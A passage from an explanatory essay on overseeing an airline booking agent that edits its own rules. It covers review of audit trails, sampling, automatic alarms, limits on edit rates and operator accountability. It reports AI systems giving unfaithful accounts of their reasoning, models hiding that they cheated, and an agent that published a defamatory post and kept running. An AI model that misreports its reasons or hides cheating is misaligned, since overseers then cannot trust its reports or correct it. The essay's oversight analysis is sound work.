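The sample record labels the agent's reason "unverified" because a language model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

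Those models are old, but evidence from 2026 gives little reason to trust newer ones more. Most of the frontier models that AISI caught cheating didn't admit it when asked. The agent MJ Rathbun's account was also confused. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but it also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. It wrote of its personality file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

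Suppose the booking agent proposes a new rule to offer refunds to upset customers and says its reason is fairness. The real cause may be a memory that refunds lead to high ratings, as in the simulated customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested. An investigator who believed the stated reason would leave that memory in place, and the agent might soon propose a similar rule.

The airline can test the agent's stated reason for an edit. Engineers restore the agent to its state just before the edit and let it propose edits again, with and without the conversation that supposedly prompted the change. If it writes the refund rule in 14 of 20 runs with the conversation and 13 of 20 without it, the conversation probably wasn't the cause. They can then remove the memory about ratings and repeat the test. This is too much work for every edit, but reasonable after a serious incident.

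A false reason for an edit doesn't invalidate the gate's decision, because the gate tests what the edit does. Stated reasons are still worth keeping in the audit trail because they suggest where reviewers might look.

### More entries than anyone can read

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of the 78 or so rules accepted in a run needs about six and a half hours, not counting time to read transcripts. If edits arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the log helps people investigate accidents but does little to prevent them.

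The FAA's order calls sampling the primary means of assessing a developer's processes and data. An inspector might pick one requirement and follow it through the design and code to the test results. The airline's reviewer could likewise follow one rule from the conversation that triggered it to the live prompt. Sampling works well for detecting a process that often fails, but poorly for finding a few bad edits. If 4 of 78 accepted rules are harmful, a random sample of 10 has a 43% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer should therefore read every edit that affects consent or identity checks and sample the rest.

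Summaries of the audit trail save time, but a model that writes them may leave out an important entry, just as OpenClaw may have lost Summer Yue's instruction when it shortened a long conversation. A program can count accepted, rejected and refused edits without that risk. Any written summary should link each statement to the entries that support it.

Automatic alarms can detect problems that a careful reader of individual entries would miss. In one experiment by Tayebati and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna scored 0.017 higher than the same agent without self-editing in the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter. Over the same period, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate, so a reviewer might have approved all 70 records. An alarm on the falling score could have stopped the decline, but only if the airline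 had kept running the baseline agent on some tasks for comparison. Alarms also work only for problems that somebody thought to measure.

The remaining option is to slow the edits down. If the manager can properly review ten free-text rules a day, the gate should install no more than ten a day and hold the rest in the test environment. Useful corrections then wait longer, but of these measures, only this one lets a person know about every change before it affects customers. Preferences chosen from a fixed list, such as an aisle seat, don't need to wait.

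### Who is answerable

An agent can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so naming it as the proposer of an edit doesn't make it answerable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. This was a small claim in one province and the chatbot didn't edit itself, but an airline would struggle to explain why it shouldn't also be responsible for a rule its agent wrote.

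Inside the airline, the authority field should determine who is responsible for an edit. A person who approves an individual edit answers for that approval. If the gate accepts an edit under the change control plan, the manager who signed the plan answers for letting the gate decide. The FDA's rules on electronic records similarly require companies to have written policies that hold people accountable for actions taken under their electronic signatures.

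MJ Rathbun's operator said they gave the agent very little supervision and had told it to respond to comments without asking. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator apologised to Shambaugh but never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Even if the agent wrote every word of SOUL.md and the post, a person had let it edit its own instructions, publish without review and keep running afterwards. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators and make operators liable.

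Naming a manager in the authority field is not enough if that manager lacks the time to review edits or the power to stop the agent. The senior managers who set the workload or withheld the power then share the responsibility, and the airline should record their decisions too.
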